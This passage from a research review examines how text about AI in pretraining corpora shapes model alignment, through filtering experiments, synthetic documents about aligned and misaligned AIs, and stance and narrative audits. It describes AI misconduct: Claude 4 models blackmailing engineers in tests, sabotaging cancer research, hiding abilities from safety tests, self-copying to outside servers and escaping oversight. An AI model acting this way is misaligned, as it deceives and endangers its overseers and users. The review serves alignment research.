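The immediate rule removes a document that mentions Skynet or OpenAI even once. The paired rule requires both a term for an intelligent entity and a term from one of the four negative groups, so it flags a page containing "robot" only if the page also contains a negative term such as "dangerous." The patterns ignore case and search the whole document, so the two terms can be many pages apart.

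The paired rule is a rough way to detect depicted conduct. It matches text that mentions both an agent and something bad, whether or not the agent did the bad thing. It therefore matches both "The robot deceives its crew" and "The crew, which deceives its robot, is caught". It would also match a report on a robot football tournament, because "goals" is one of the negative nouns.

To tune the list, Tice and colleagues labelled 529 documents by hand. In 230 of them, an intelligent non-human entity was in conflict with humans. The rest were neutral writing about AI, text unrelated to AI and a few naturally occurring portrayals of well-behaved AIs. They wanted the blocklist to catch all 230 while flagging less than 10 percent of the training data. They put recall ahead of precision because the experiment needed a corpus with as little AI discourse as possible.

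Full recall on these 230 documents would be weaker evidence than it sounds, because the team built the list to catch them. Catching all 230 would imply with 95 percent confidence that recall was above 98.7 percent (0.987^230 ≈ 0.05) only if they were a random sample of all such documents and the team had finished the list before seeing them. The team also found many of its 529 documents by searching for science fiction terms or by taking articles from LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk. Stories that avoid the usual vocabulary, as the story of the ship's computer might, were so less likely to be in the test.

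### What the blocklist removed

The blocklist flagged 9.30 percent of the pretraining data, about 46.5 billion tokens, and 7.88 percent of the midtraining data. Tice and colleagues replaced the flagged text with random documents from the rest of the data, so the filtered corpus stayed the same size but repeated about a tenth of its documents.

Most flagged documents matched the paired rule, and general AI terms accounted for most of the others. The most common triggers included "machine learning", "neural networks" and "transformers", along with the pair "agents" and "risk". Some of these terms have other meanings. A text about insurance agents or infectious agents may mention risk, and an electricity company's website may mention transformers. The main subjects of the flagged text included science, software, the military, government, biology and ecology, and these other meanings could explain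 the last two.

Tice and colleagues reprint excerpts from three flagged midtraining documents:

- A news report covers a public meeting at Carnegie Mellon University about the ethics of military AI. The only machine it describes in action is a robot that finds land mines.
- A podcast transcript consists mostly of an advertisement for a free course on professional networking. A guest then argues that humans would be in "genocidal conflict" with any other species of equal intelligence.
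- An essay praises AI for helping to diagnose cancer, then calls it "dangerous snake oil" when people apply it badly.

None of the excerpts shows an AI deceiving anyone or resisting control. They are probably more relevant than a typical flagged document, because GPT-5.1 had also selected them in a separate analysis.

The team didn't report the blocklist's precision, although the other 299 labelled documents could have provided a rough estimate of how often it flags harmless text. Precision could be very low. If documents in which an AI harms or deceives someone made up 0.5 percent of the pretraining data, they would be only about 5 percent of what the blocklist removed, even if it caught all of them. The paired rule is also more likely to flag long documents, as C4's bad-word list was.

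Tice and colleagues acknowledge most of this. They call a rule-based filter unsuitable for production models and suggest that later researchers use trained classifiers. Removing too much was acceptable for their purposes because they wanted to know whether AI discourse has any effect at all.

### The experiment

The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text from DCLM, an open corpus, followed by 50 billion tokens of midtraining. Each model cost about $35,000 to train. The main comparison has four models, which differ only in their text about AI:

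- The unfiltered model saw the ordinary corpus.
- The filtered model saw the corpus without the flagged documents.
- The misaligned-AI model saw the ordinary corpus plus 5.5 billion tokens of synthetic documents about misbehaving AIs.
- The aligned-AI model saw the ordinary corpus plus the same amount of text about well-behaved AIs.

To measure misalignment, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions, each with a scenario and two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can either give it the developers' goals or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own values while it appears to follow the official ones. Claude based 2,671 questions on articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the other 1,503 on a textbook. The team generated synthetic documents only for the article questions, an average of about 2,800 aligned and 2,800 misaligned documents per question. The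 textbook questions test whether the documents' effect carries over to scenarios they didn't cover.

The table gives the percentage of misaligned choices. The last column covers the article questions after post-training, with a system prompt that describes the model as a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant.

| Training text about AI | Articles, base model | Textbook, base model | Articles, after post-training |
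|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 45 | 40 | 34 |
| Filtered by the blocklist | 31 | 22 | 28 |
| Misaligned AIs added throughout | 51 | 40 | 21 |
| Misaligned AIs added at the very end | 74 | 68 | 43 |
| Aligned AIs added throughout | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Aligned AIs added at the very end | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Filtered, then aligned AIs added throughout | 4 | 4 | 7 |

The rows for text added "at the very end" come from additional models that the team trained on one billion extra tokens after midtraining. Half of these tokens were synthetic documents. This was about a tenth of the synthetic text that the other models saw, but it had a larger effect on the base models. Documents about misbehaving AIs raised misaligned choices from 45 to 74 percent when they were concentrated at the end, but did little damage when they were spread throughout training.

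Post-training used about two million example conversations, then pairs of better and worse answers. It narrowed the differences between the models without removing them. Surprisingly, the model that had read about misbehaving AIs throughout training then made misaligned choices less often (21 percent) than the unfiltered model (34 percent) or the filtered one (28 percent). Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target, as Li and colleagues found for toxic text. This explanation doesn't account for why models that read the same kind of documents at the end stayed worse than the baseline.

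Without a system prompt, the aligned-AI model's rate rose from 9 to 13 percent in post-training. The team attributes the increase to a mismatch between its synthetic documents, which were about AIs that deceive people or seek power, and the open safety datasets it used for post-training, which mostly cover toxic language and requests for dangerous information. Post-training data therefore has the same gap that Mendu and colleagues' harm categories leave in audits of pretraining text.

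### Conduct as a category

The two models that received synthetic documents at the very end provide the cleanest evidence that auditors should label how AIs behave in a document. Both sets of documents include research papers, news articles, lectures, textbook chapters, science fiction and film summaries. They cover the same scenarios and differ mainly in what the AI chooses to do. Training on one set lowered the rate of misaligned choices to 1 percent, and training on the other raised it to 74 percent. Labels for topic, format or toxicity would give nearly the same counts for both sets.

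The blocklist can't tell the aligned documents from the misaligned ones either, because many of the aligned documents describe a bad action that the AI considers and declines. One sample is written as a research paper about an AI monitor that finds a security flaw in another system's code and reports it. The text discusses deception, risk and the possibility of staying silent, so it matches the paired rule many times. When the team combined filtering with aligned documents, it added the documents after filtering. If the team had filtered last, the blocklist would have removed much of the text that helped most.

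It is less certain that these documents work because they show the AI considering and declining the bad action. The team did not compare them with equally detailed documents in which the AI behaves well and never considers an alternative. The documents also resemble the test, since the team generated them from the article questions. Scores on the textbook questions improved almost as much, which rules out simple memorisation, but those questions come from the same field and have the same two-choice form.

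Whether the documents show good or bad AIs seems to matter less on tests that differ more from the documents. OpenAI used the same documents in its midtraining experiment and gave its models a range of chat tests. On most of these, it made little difference which kind of AI the documents had shown, and both models did at least as well as one that had seen neither kind of document. The two exceptions were a blackmail scenario, where documents about good AIs gave better results, and a test of concern for human well-being, where documents about bad AIs did. OpenAI suggests that reading about alignment at all may have helped, regardless of what the AIs did. If so, a topic label would predict these results about as well as a label for conduct.

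Baines and colleagues provide evidence that depictions of AI conduct affect a model's behavior more than general descriptions do. They midtrained models on their shipping charter and tested them on two clauses that later training examples did not cover. Midtraining raised compliance with these clauses from 19 to 53 percent in one model and from 26 to 37 percent in another. Both gains shrank when the researchers replaced the documents showing AIs applying the two clauses with the same amount of text describing such compliance in general terms. An audit should therefore distinguish a story in which an AI accepts shutdown from an essay that describes AIs as accepting it.

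None of these experiments varied a document's stance toward the AI's conduct separately from the conduct itself. Some of the misaligned documents that Tice and colleagues reprint describe what the AI does without approving of it. One is a textbook chapter, framed as a cautionary case study, about an AI that hides its abilities during a safety test. It includes a disclaimer that it doesn't endorse deception. A film summary from the same set is fairly sympathetic to an AI that withholds part of its reasoning from evaluators so that it can go on doing good. The two documents have the same label in the experiment, so nobody can tell whether the disclaimer reduced the chapter's effect.

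Even whether an AI behaves well or badly can be hard to label. In one document labeled aligned, an AI refuses a foreign government's offer of computing power in return for its services. But the AI has already copied itself to external servers, which most alignment researchers would consider a serious failure. In another, an AI that has escaped human oversight decides against conquest and chooses to reflect on its purpose, but it never gives control back. The team's label records only the choice that each document was meant to illustrate. An auditor working with natural text would have to label individual acts or write a rule for documents that contain both good and bad ones.

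### How much the filtering result shows

Filtering lowered misaligned choices from 45 to 31 percent on the article questions and from 40 to 22 percent on the textbook questions. Tice and colleagues take this as evidence that ordinary writing about AI makes models less aligned. The result fits their hypothesis, but it can't show which kind of text was responsible, because the blocklist removed so many. Along with stories about murderous robots, it removed neutral articles on neural networks, company news and probably many insurance pages. Removing any of these could have contributed to the drop, as could the repeated documents that replaced them.

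Researchers could learn more by removing different kinds of text separately, as format labels would let them do with fiction and other writing about AI. They could train one model without only the documents in which an AI behaves badly, and other models without the same amount of neutral technical writing or unrelated text. To build these corpora, they would need labels for how AIs behave in each document.

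The team trained only one model per condition, so chance also matters more than usual. The standard errors it reports, about one or two percentage points, come from asking each question with four wordings and in both answer orders. They don't measure how much the result would change if the team retrained the same model from a different random start. Tice and colleagues reply that other researchers have found training surprisingly stable between random starts, and that they tested their own models at several points during midtraining.

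This reply is fairly convincing for the aligned documents. The team added them to six base models, at three stages, with and without filtering, and all six made misaligned choices less than 10 percent of the time. The evidence for filtering is weaker. Filtering lowered the rate from 9 to 4 percent when aligned documents were present throughout training, and from 6 to 2 percent when they appeared only in midtraining. When they were added at the end, the filtered model did slightly worse than the unfiltered one (3 percent against 1 percent).

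The questions are also simple. A model that guessed at random would make misaligned choices 50 percent of the time, which is close to the unfiltered model's 45 percent. Some of this may come from favouring whichever option is listed first, a habit that was strongest in the unfiltered model. Because each question appears in both orders, this habit pulls a model's score towards 50 percent. It probably can't explain the whole gap, though. If the unfiltered model had answered a fifth of the questions by position alone, its rate on the rest would still be about 43 percent.

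Tice and colleagues checked the questions with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model. It chose the misaligned action less than 1 percent of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99 percent of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. The right answers are therefore obvious to a strong model. In a small base model, the test measures the model's prediction of what an AI assistant would do. Tice and colleagues say their models are too weak for realistic tests that require carrying out a long task with tools.

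Better general training may also produce much of the same improvement. OLMo 2 7B, an open model of similar size that does far better on standard benchmarks, made misaligned choices 8 percent of the time with the helpful, honest and harmless system prompt, compared with 9 percent for the aligned-AI model. Tice and colleagues also found that none of their four main models resisted emergent misalignment, in which training on narrowly harmful examples leads to broadly harmful behaviour.

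### Anthropic's account of science fiction

Anthropic arrived at a similar hypothesis by trying to explain bad behaviour in a finished model. Kutasov and colleagues considered three possible reasons why Claude 4 models blackmailed engineers in tests. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or the behaviour might have spread from training on other skills. The third possibility was that safety training hadn't covered this kind of situation, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

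Kutasov and colleagues favour the third explanation. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat, but in the blackmail tests the model works on its own with access to tools such as email. They think the model treats the test prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaves as an AI in such a story would. In a related test, where the model could sabotage cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude". This is what one would expect if safety training had mostly shaped a character called Claude without changing how the model portrays other AIs.

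To change those ideas, the researchers trained a base model on 14 million tokens of stories in which an AI follows Anthropic's principles. The stories weren't about blackmail or the other test scenarios, yet they significantly reduced misbehaviour in the tests. In a later experiment, adding about 12,000 stories to the other training documents cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of these stories narrated how the AI character thinks and copes during ordinary difficult conversations. The researchers don't know which features of the stories matter, and suggest that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might work.

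The experiments support the idea that a model falls back on expectations about AI from its training text. Kutasov and colleagues say only that science fiction is the most likely source of the bad expectations, and nobody tested this by removing it and retraining the model. Public accounts were less careful. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes Anthropic as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". That description also covers news reports, forum posts and safety research. Auditors who labelled conduct and format together could at least establish how much of the text fitting the description is fiction.

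Tice and colleagues found that two sets of stories reduced misaligned choices far less than the documents based on test scenarios did. The first set was 5,219 public-domain works rewritten to include a kind AI companion, so that Huckleberry Finn, for example, travels with a loyal machine. The second was 28,872 stories about a virtuous being with a made-up name. The team offers several possible reasons: novels spend most of their words on plot and scenery, the stories rarely involve high stakes, and a 6.9-billion-parameter model may be too small to apply their lessons elsewhere.

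The two results don't necessarily conflict. Anthropic used larger models and had its stories explain the AI's reasons, and those reasons seem to matter. In a separate experiment with chat transcripts, Kutasov and colleagues found that examples of an assistant declining to misbehave lowered the misbehaviour rate from 22 to 15 percent. Examples that also gave ethical reasons lowered it to about 3 percent. A count of stories with well-behaved AIs would combine texts with very different effects, so an auditor may want to record whether the AI explains its choice.

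### Should developers filter AI discourse?

The proposal to remove such text predates the experiment. *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset* suggests leaving out whole forums and the machine learning papers on a major preprint server, an approach the author compares to a sledgehammer. But the author's aim was to keep a model from learning how it works and how people might detect or stop a misaligned AI. Filtering for that purpose would target accurate technical writing and could leave films about evil robots in place.

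Tice and colleagues see some merit in filtering out detailed discussion of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, since it could help the model detect when it is being monitored. But they don't recommend filtering AI discourse in general. Doing so brought an improvement of only six percentage points after post-training (34 to 28 percent), and two points when the corpus also contained aligned documents (9 to 7 percent). They think these gains don't justify the effort of filtering a huge corpus and the risk of losing useful text.

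Adding aligned documents throughout training also lowered the average score on seven standard benchmarks from 49 to 45 percent, compared with 48 percent for filtering alone. Most of the drop came from two tests of science and everyday reasoning, where scores fell by 11 points each. When the team added the documents later in training, the average was 47 percent.

Filtering may also leave a model ignorant of AI risk. Such a model would be a poor assistant for alignment researchers and couldn't explain the subject well to a policymaker. It might even be less safe, because a model that has never read that cheating on a test is a known failure of AI systems has less basis for recognising the behaviour as wrong when training accidentally rewards it. Tice and colleagues think their filtered model probably knew little about deceptive AI. On a personality test, it scored higher than the unfiltered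 model for traits such as psychopathy, which they interpret as a sign that it answered almost at random and had a poor idea of how an AI should behave.

Other critics doubt that the text matters much for advanced systems. *Should we avoid talking about AI dangers*, on the website for the AI risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI smart enough to be dangerous could work out for itself that resources are useful and that it can't achieve anything once it's switched off. This is a serious objection to relying on filtering for safety, but it doesn't apply to the blackmail in Anthropic's tests if the model was imitating a character, since imitation depends on what the model has read.

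The AI Futures Project accepts that self-fulfilling misalignment can happen, but argues that it usually requires very prominent text and little later training against the behaviour. It also argues that anything its own staff write adds very little to the thousands of existing stories. The experiments partly support the first argument. Documents about bad AIs had their greatest effect when they came last and made up half the text, and post-training weakened that effect. The second argument applies to one author deciding whether to publish, but a developer choosing a corpus can exclude AI discourse in bulk, and removing most of it did change the base model's answers.

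No list of AI terms could remove every relevant text. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports that an assistant can also pick up traits from stories about human characters who resemble it.

For future models, Tice and colleagues suggest adding text about well-behaved AIs, putting existing discussion of misalignment into a helpful context, and removing only the most harmful material. To do this, a developer would have to sort AI discourse into text to keep, text to rewrite and text to delete, but the blocklist gives all of it the same flag.

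## Audits of political stance and of narrative

A developer would need labels for each text's stance and for what its characters do to sort AI discourse into text to keep, rewrite or delete. Word lists don't reliably detect either. But researchers have measured similar properties across open corpora for other reasons. One team labelled political stance, and another rated how strongly texts present characters' thoughts, conflicts and changes.

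### Counting left-leaning and right-leaning documents

Language models tend to give left-leaning answers to political questions. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev et al., 2025) examines whether the models' training text leans the same way. It covers the data behind OLMo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia, three open models chosen because their corpora don't overlap.

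The team drew random samples by reservoir sampling. The program keeps the first *N* documents it reads, then keeps the *i*-th document with probability *N*/*i*, replacing a random document already in the sample. This gives every document the same chance of selection, even if the size of the corpus isn't known in advance. *N* was 500,000 for OLMo 3's main corpus and 200,000 for most of the others. The team left out code and mathematics, then removed text that wasn't in English.

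Two language models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B, labelled each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. When their labels differed, the final label was Gemma's. "Neutral" covers both text with no political content and political text without a clear leaning.

| Training data | Use | Left (%) | Right (%) | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | pretraining, OLMo 3 | 3.84 | 2.17 | 1.8 |
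| Dolmino 3 | midtraining, OLMo 3 | 3.06 | 1.85 | 1.7 |
| RefinedWeb | pretraining, Falcon2 | 3.13 | 1.38 | 2.3 |
| The Pile | pretraining, Pythia | 4.46 | 1.75 | 2.6 |
| Example dialogues | fine-tuning, OLMo 3 | 2.27 | 0.36 | 6.3 |
| Preference pairs | DPO, OLMo 3 | 1.88 | 0.42 | 4.5 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every dataset. This was also true of the data for the previous model, OLMo 2, where the ratio ranged from about 3 in the pretraining corpus to 12 in the fine-tuning dialogues. The highest ratios come from datasets with very little political text. OLMo 2's dialogues, for example, contained only 242 right-leaning documents out of 193,447.

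The exact ratios are less certain than they look. Dolma 3's 95 percent confidence interval, 1.73 to 1.82, accounts for sampling error but not classifier error. In a test on hand-labelled web documents, the classifier found 81 percent of left-leaning documents and 89 percent of right-leaning ones. Correcting for its measured precision and recall would raise Dolma 3's ratio to about 2.2.

Even that correction may not hold, because 145 of the 200 test documents were political, whereas about 94 percent of Dolma 3 is neutral. If the classifier mislabelled 1 percent of the neutral documents as right-leaning, those errors would make up more than 40 percent of the right-leaning total. Mislabelling neutral documents as left-leaning would inflate the left-leaning total instead.

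An independent check supports the direction of the skew. Ceron and colleagues counted documents from well-known American news outlets in RefinedWeb and OLMo 2's corpora, then weighted the counts to correct for the large number of left-leaning outlets on their list. Left-leaning outlets still supplied 59 to 65 percent of the weighted total.

Uniform sampling works for political stance because about one pretraining document in 20 leans left or right. If only one in 10,000 showed an AI deceiving its operators, the Dolma 3 sample of 473,837 documents would contain about 47, too few to compare fiction with news, or documents that approve of the deception with those that condemn it.

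### Labelling stance on a particular issue

A left or right label has no obvious counterpart for AI conduct. The team's next step is easier to adapt, because it measures stance towards eight specific policies, such as expanded environmental protection and restrictive migration policy. GPT-5.4 mini receives the text, one policy and examples of support and opposition. It then works through three questions:

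1. Does the text discuss this policy? The prompt warns that "a merely related topic does not count".
2. If so, does the text take a position on it?
3. If it does, is the position mainly for or against? When conflicting positions balance, the answer is "neutral".

The output has one field for whether the text discusses the policy and another for the text's stance on it, so a text that never mentions migration gets a different record from one that describes migration policy impartially.

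An auditor could replace the policy with a type of conduct, such as an AI deceiving the people it works for. A newspaper report on Anthropic's blackmail tests would count as discussing the conduct without supporting it, and an essay defending an AI's lie would count as supporting it. The two misaligned documents from Tice and colleagues' experiment would probably get different labels too, since one is a textbook chapter with a disclaimer and the other is a film summary sympathetic to its AI.

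*The Many Morals of AI* (2026) applies a simpler stance label to AI itself, prompting a model to say in one word whether a news story represents AI positively, negatively or neutrally. This is a reasonable way to measure the tone of news coverage, but it merges the AI's conduct with the story's stance towards it. A story could be labelled negative because the AI in it lied or because the journalist disapproved of a harmless product. A model could also take the wording of one version of the prompt, "evaluative stance of AI in the story", to mean the AI's own attitude.

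People find political stance moderately hard to label. Two annotators labelled 200 documents from Dolma for all eight policies, and their average Cohen's kappa was 0.65. Agreement was highest on environmental protection (0.89) and lowest on restrictive financial policy (0.48). Measured against the final human labels, GPT-5.4 mini had an average precision of 0.78 and a recall of 0.84.

Stance towards an AI character may be even harder to identify than political stance. Columnists usually state their position, but a novelist can show approval of an AI's lie by having the lie save a crew.

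To summarise a corpus, Ceron and colleagues calculate a score for each policy:

S = (supporting − opposing) / (supporting + opposing)

In a sample of The Pile, 1,061 documents supported expanded environmental protection and 313 opposed it, which gives a score of 0.54. For liberal economic policy, 611 documents were supportive and 1,680 were opposed, which gives −0.47. The score measures only the balance between support and opposition, so ten supporting documents and three opposing ones would also give 0.54. An audit of AI portrayals should also report the counts, because experiments with synthetic documents suggest that the amount of text matters.

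### Does the corpus explain the model's positions?

The team compared these scores with the models' own positions, which it measured with 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries. One statement was a proposal for free childcare for all parents for at least three days a week. Each model answered every statement 2,160 times (30 times for each combination of six wordings and 12 prompts), and the team combined the answers into a score for each of the eight policies. The correlation between a model's scores and those of its training data averaged 0.88.

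That correlation is high, but each correlation in the average is based on only eight points, one per policy. At that sample size, a correlation of 0.88 has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.46 to 0.98. The average covers seven pairings of a model with a dataset, but five of them are stages of OLMo's training and so aren't independent. For Pythia, the correlation wasn't statistically significant.

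A more serious problem is that the corpora resemble one another. The average correlation between the policy scores of any two pretraining corpora is 0.96, and between RefinedWeb and The Pile it is 0.997. Suppose a model *M* has a correlation of 0.88 with corpus *A*, and *A* has a correlation of 0.997 with corpus *B*. The correlation between *M* and *B* must then lie within

r(M,A) × r(A,B) ± √[(1 − r(M,A)²)(1 − r(A,B)²)]

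This works out at 0.84 to 0.91. A model trained on RefinedWeb would therefore match The Pile about equally well without having been trained on any of it. The comparison can't show that a model's positions came from its own corpus, because almost any large web corpus would have matched.

The language models that label the documents could also affect the result. If they share a political leaning with the models under test, they could make the two sets of scores look more alike. The choice of labeller matters for some policies. In an earlier round of the study, Llama 3.1 70B labelled the documents, and OLMo 2's pretraining corpora were slightly opposed to an open foreign policy. In the current round, with different classifiers, 859 documents in the main OLMo 2 corpus support it and 534 oppose it.

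Ceron and colleagues accept that their correlation doesn't establish a cause. To establish one, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models on texts that differ in stance but match in subject, language and quantity.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, came close to this design. They continued the pretraining of Llama 2 13B, which had seen relatively little Chinese, on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

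- news articles that the Chinese government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted ones by topic and date
- random web pages that excluded both kinds of article

After each model had the same English post-training, the researchers asked it about China's leaders and institutions and compared its answers with the base model's. The model trained on 6,400 scripted articles gave the answer more favourable to the government almost 80 percent of the time. Training on the other two sets also made answers more favourable, but by less. Without these comparisons, the researchers might have attributed the whole effect to the scripting, though part of it comes from training on any Chinese text. The matched articles are the most important comparison because they cover similar events, which helps separate the effect of the government's wording from that of the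 subject.

The size of the effect may not carry over to ordinary pretraining, because the scripted articles came at the end and made up all of the added text. Tice and colleagues found that documents about misbehaving AIs had a much larger effect when they came last.

The same study also shows that an audit of web domains can reveal little about stance. Waight and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open web corpus, for long passages shared with state-coordinated articles. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent, and in up to 24 percent of documents that mention particular political leaders or institutions. Only 12 percent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a list of domains would have missed most of them.

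For AI portrayals, the equivalent experiment would use two sets of stories in which an AI tells the same lies, with one set approving of the lies and the other condemning them. Researchers would also need to test how the trained model behaves, because answers to a voting questionnaire are only stated opinions, and the models in Baines and colleagues' charter experiment didn't always act on the opinions they stated.

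### Eleven dimensions of narrative

Kutasov and colleagues found that examples of good conduct worked better when the assistant also explained its ethical reasons. Stance labels can't identify texts that explain a character's reasons, since an author can approve of a character without showing what the character thinks. Johnson and colleagues offer a way to measure how much a text shows of a character's thinking. They treat narrative as a matter of degree and rate short passages from Dolma on eleven dimensions.

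| Element | Dimension | What the rating measures |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Focalization | how far a character's perspective shapes the account |
| Agency | Emotion | how central a character's feelings are |
| Agency | Cognition | how central a character's thoughts, reasons and goals are |
| Agency | Change of state | how central a change in a character's condition is |
| Agency | Conflict | how central opposition or tension is |
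| Setting | Concreteness | how tangible the things described are |
| Setting | Temporal grounding | how firmly the text places the reader in a time |
| Setting | Spatial grounding | how firmly it places the reader somewhere |
| Setting | Sensory detail | how central sights, sounds and other sensations are |
| Events | Temporal order | whether one event clearly comes before another |
| Events | Causal relation | whether one event causes or enables another |

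The agency and setting dimensions use a scale from 1 to 5. For cognition, a passage that only says a woman sat at her desk scores 1, and one in which she keeps thinking about a problem scores 5. A separate program finds the words that mark events, and the labeller then judges neighbouring pairs. The number of events per token is added as a twelfth feature.

The team built the labels in three stages. One researcher labelled 400 three-sentence passages by hand, and two other people labelled subsets to check for agreement. After comparing three large models' labels with the human ones, the team chose Gemma 4 31B to label 25,000 passages. The team then trained NarraBERT, which consists of two small classifiers, on these labels, and used another sample of passages with more events to train the part that labels events. NarraBERT labelled about 13 million passages from 3.7 million documents, producing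 the dataset NarraDolma.

NarraBERT is only slightly less reliable than a second human annotator. Krippendorff's alpha between people averaged 0.75 for agency and 0.69 for setting. Between NarraBERT and the human labels, the scores for individual dimensions average 0.71 for agency and 0.64 for setting, and the reported average for both together is 0.68. Change of state was the least reliable agency dimension, at 0.69 between people and 0.62 for NarraBERT. An auditor interested in how an AI's actions turn out would want that dimension to be among the most reliable.

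### Where narrative qualities occur

Most NarraDolma passages score close to 1 on all five agency dimensions, even though three-quarters of them come from text that an earlier classifier had rated as probable narrative. Setting scores vary more, since dates and place names are common in all sorts of web text. Because NarraDolma deliberately over-represents narrative, its averages are useful for comparing kinds of text, but they don't show how much of Dolma is narrative.

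By source, Reddit posts and Project Gutenberg books score high on focalization and conflict and low on temporal grounding, while Wikipedia shows the reverse. By topic, pages about history score high on temporal grounding and low on focalization, while pages about literature and social life show the opposite pattern. Crime & Law scores high on conflict but low on focalization, presumably because court reports describe conflicts from an outsider's perspective. By format, focalization is high in creative writing, personal blogs, user reviews and comment sections. Tutorials score high on concreteness and low on most other dimensions.

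Crime & Law combines plenty of conflict with little access to anyone's thoughts, and this combination could be useful for sorting AI discourse. A news report about a chatbot that threatened a user would probably be similar. A short story narrated by the chatbot would score high on both conflict and access to thoughts. If a model learns more from texts that show an AI's reasoning, the story could have more influence per page than the report.

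Source, topic and format are poor substitutes for these ratings. Johnson and colleagues measured how much scores vary within each category compared with NarraDolma as a whole, where 1 means they vary equally. The average was 0.96 within sources, 0.92 within topics and 0.89 within formats. Technical documentation is fairly uniform, at 0.31, but creative writing (1.01) and Reddit (1.09) vary at least as much as the whole dataset. A developer who added more creative writing to get stories rich in characters' thoughts would also add many stories that include few of those thoughts.

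The focalization and cognition dimensions have a correlation of 0.82, so an auditor with a limited budget could keep cognition, drop focalization, and lose little information. Conflict and change of state are less closely tied to a character's inner life and would need their own ratings.

The team did not train models on different amounts of narrative, so nobody yet knows whether these qualities affect what a model learns. The paper suggests such experiments, and mentions that this kind of audit could also be used in safety research on which narratives influence a model's output.

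### Agency without an agent's identity

The ratings measure how strongly a passage presents a character without recording who the character is. Take this invented passage:

*The computer thought about the order for a long time. It decided that the crew must never read it, and switched off the antenna. Then it told the captain that the hardware had failed.*

The original story should score fairly high on cognition and moderately on conflict. So should a version in which the computer decides that the crew has a right to read the order, leaves the antenna on and tells the captain the truth. Replacing "the computer" with "the first officer" would also change the scores little, because the prompt refers only to "a character". Of the three versions, only the original shows an AI deceiving someone.

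Conflicts with AI are especially hard to find because the definition of conflict includes a character's struggle with "inanimate objects like technology". A clerk fighting a jammed printer and an engineer fighting a hostile AI could get the same score.

Other methods can identify some AI characters. Šekrst counted phrases that report machine speech, such as "the chatbot said" and "the AI responded", and found 1,415 in Dolma and 138 in The Pile. These phrases are likely to be precise, but the counts are tiny for corpora of hundreds of billions of tokens or more. They would also miss every AI that has a name, as most fictional ones do. A large model could identify the AI characters in a passage, but the NarraDolma prompts don't include this task.

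### What a three-sentence passage leaves out

Three sentences are usually enough to judge whether a text describes someone's thoughts. The team also wrote its rules to suit short passages. A change of state counts even if it is unfinished or only implied, so a labeller doesn't need to know how the story ends.

Deception often takes more than three sentences to recognize. In a longer version of the ship's computer story, the computer might report the failed antenna on the first page and the crew might find the switch on the last, so no three-sentence passage would contain both. NarraDolma averages 3.6 passages, or about 11 sentences, per document. In a 300-sentence story, the sentence that exposes the lie would have only about a 4 percent chance of being sampled. Even if the sample included both moments, NarraBERT would rate them separately, and the team's analysis would then average the ratings.

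A short passage can also lead to a wrong label. An AI might agree to its own shutdown in one paragraph and copy itself to another server in the next. A labeller that saw only the first paragraph would record an AI that accepts correction. Stance labels can be wrong for the same reason, since readers may not be able to tell whether a lie is portrayed as acceptable until they see its consequences.

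Longer inputs would solve much of this for ordinary web pages. NarraBERT accepts at most 200 tokens, but many small classifiers accept 512, which is more than the median C4 page contains. Long fiction is harder, and it probably contains many of the most detailed AI characters.

Ceron and colleagues label stance for whole documents, so each label can reflect both the beginning and the end. But one label per document works only if the document has one position on one subject. A novel may include an honest AI and a treacherous one, and portray only the treacherous one as wrong. An auditor would need to read the whole novel and record each AI's conduct and the novel's stance toward it separately.

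## Training text that changes behaviour although no content label flags it

An auditor who recorded the conduct of every AI character in a corpus would still miss some text that changes a model's dispositions. Researchers have made models malicious, given them a dictator's opinions and taught them to prefer owls, all with training text that doesn't discuss AI and breaks no content rule. No list of labels can cover text that looks harmless to every reader, which is the most serious objection to adding new categories. But the texts in these experiments escape labels for different reasons, and a better scheme could catch some of them.

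### Bad help presented as good help

Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment in 2025 when they fine-tuned (briefly trained further) OpenAI's GPT-4o on a small dataset. It contained 6,000 requests for Python code, each with an answer that had a security flaw. Afterwards the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that bad advice has the same effect. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and give each question a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one. Fine-tuning on either kind of wrong answer, in any of the subjects, made the model broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning on correct answers did not. When a user needed money quickly, one model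 trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones, and an auditor is less likely to notice them.

Toxicity filters and AI blocklists would pass nearly all of this text, but an auditor could define a category for wrong or harmful help that the text presents as sound. Essential-Web's label for technical correctness is close to this. The auditor would also need to label the context, because the same answer can have different effects depending on the request. When researchers reworded the requests so that the user explicitly asked for insecure code, training on the same code no longer caused broad misalignment. Marks and colleagues describe this method, called inoculation prompting, and compare it to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play rather than for actual bullying.

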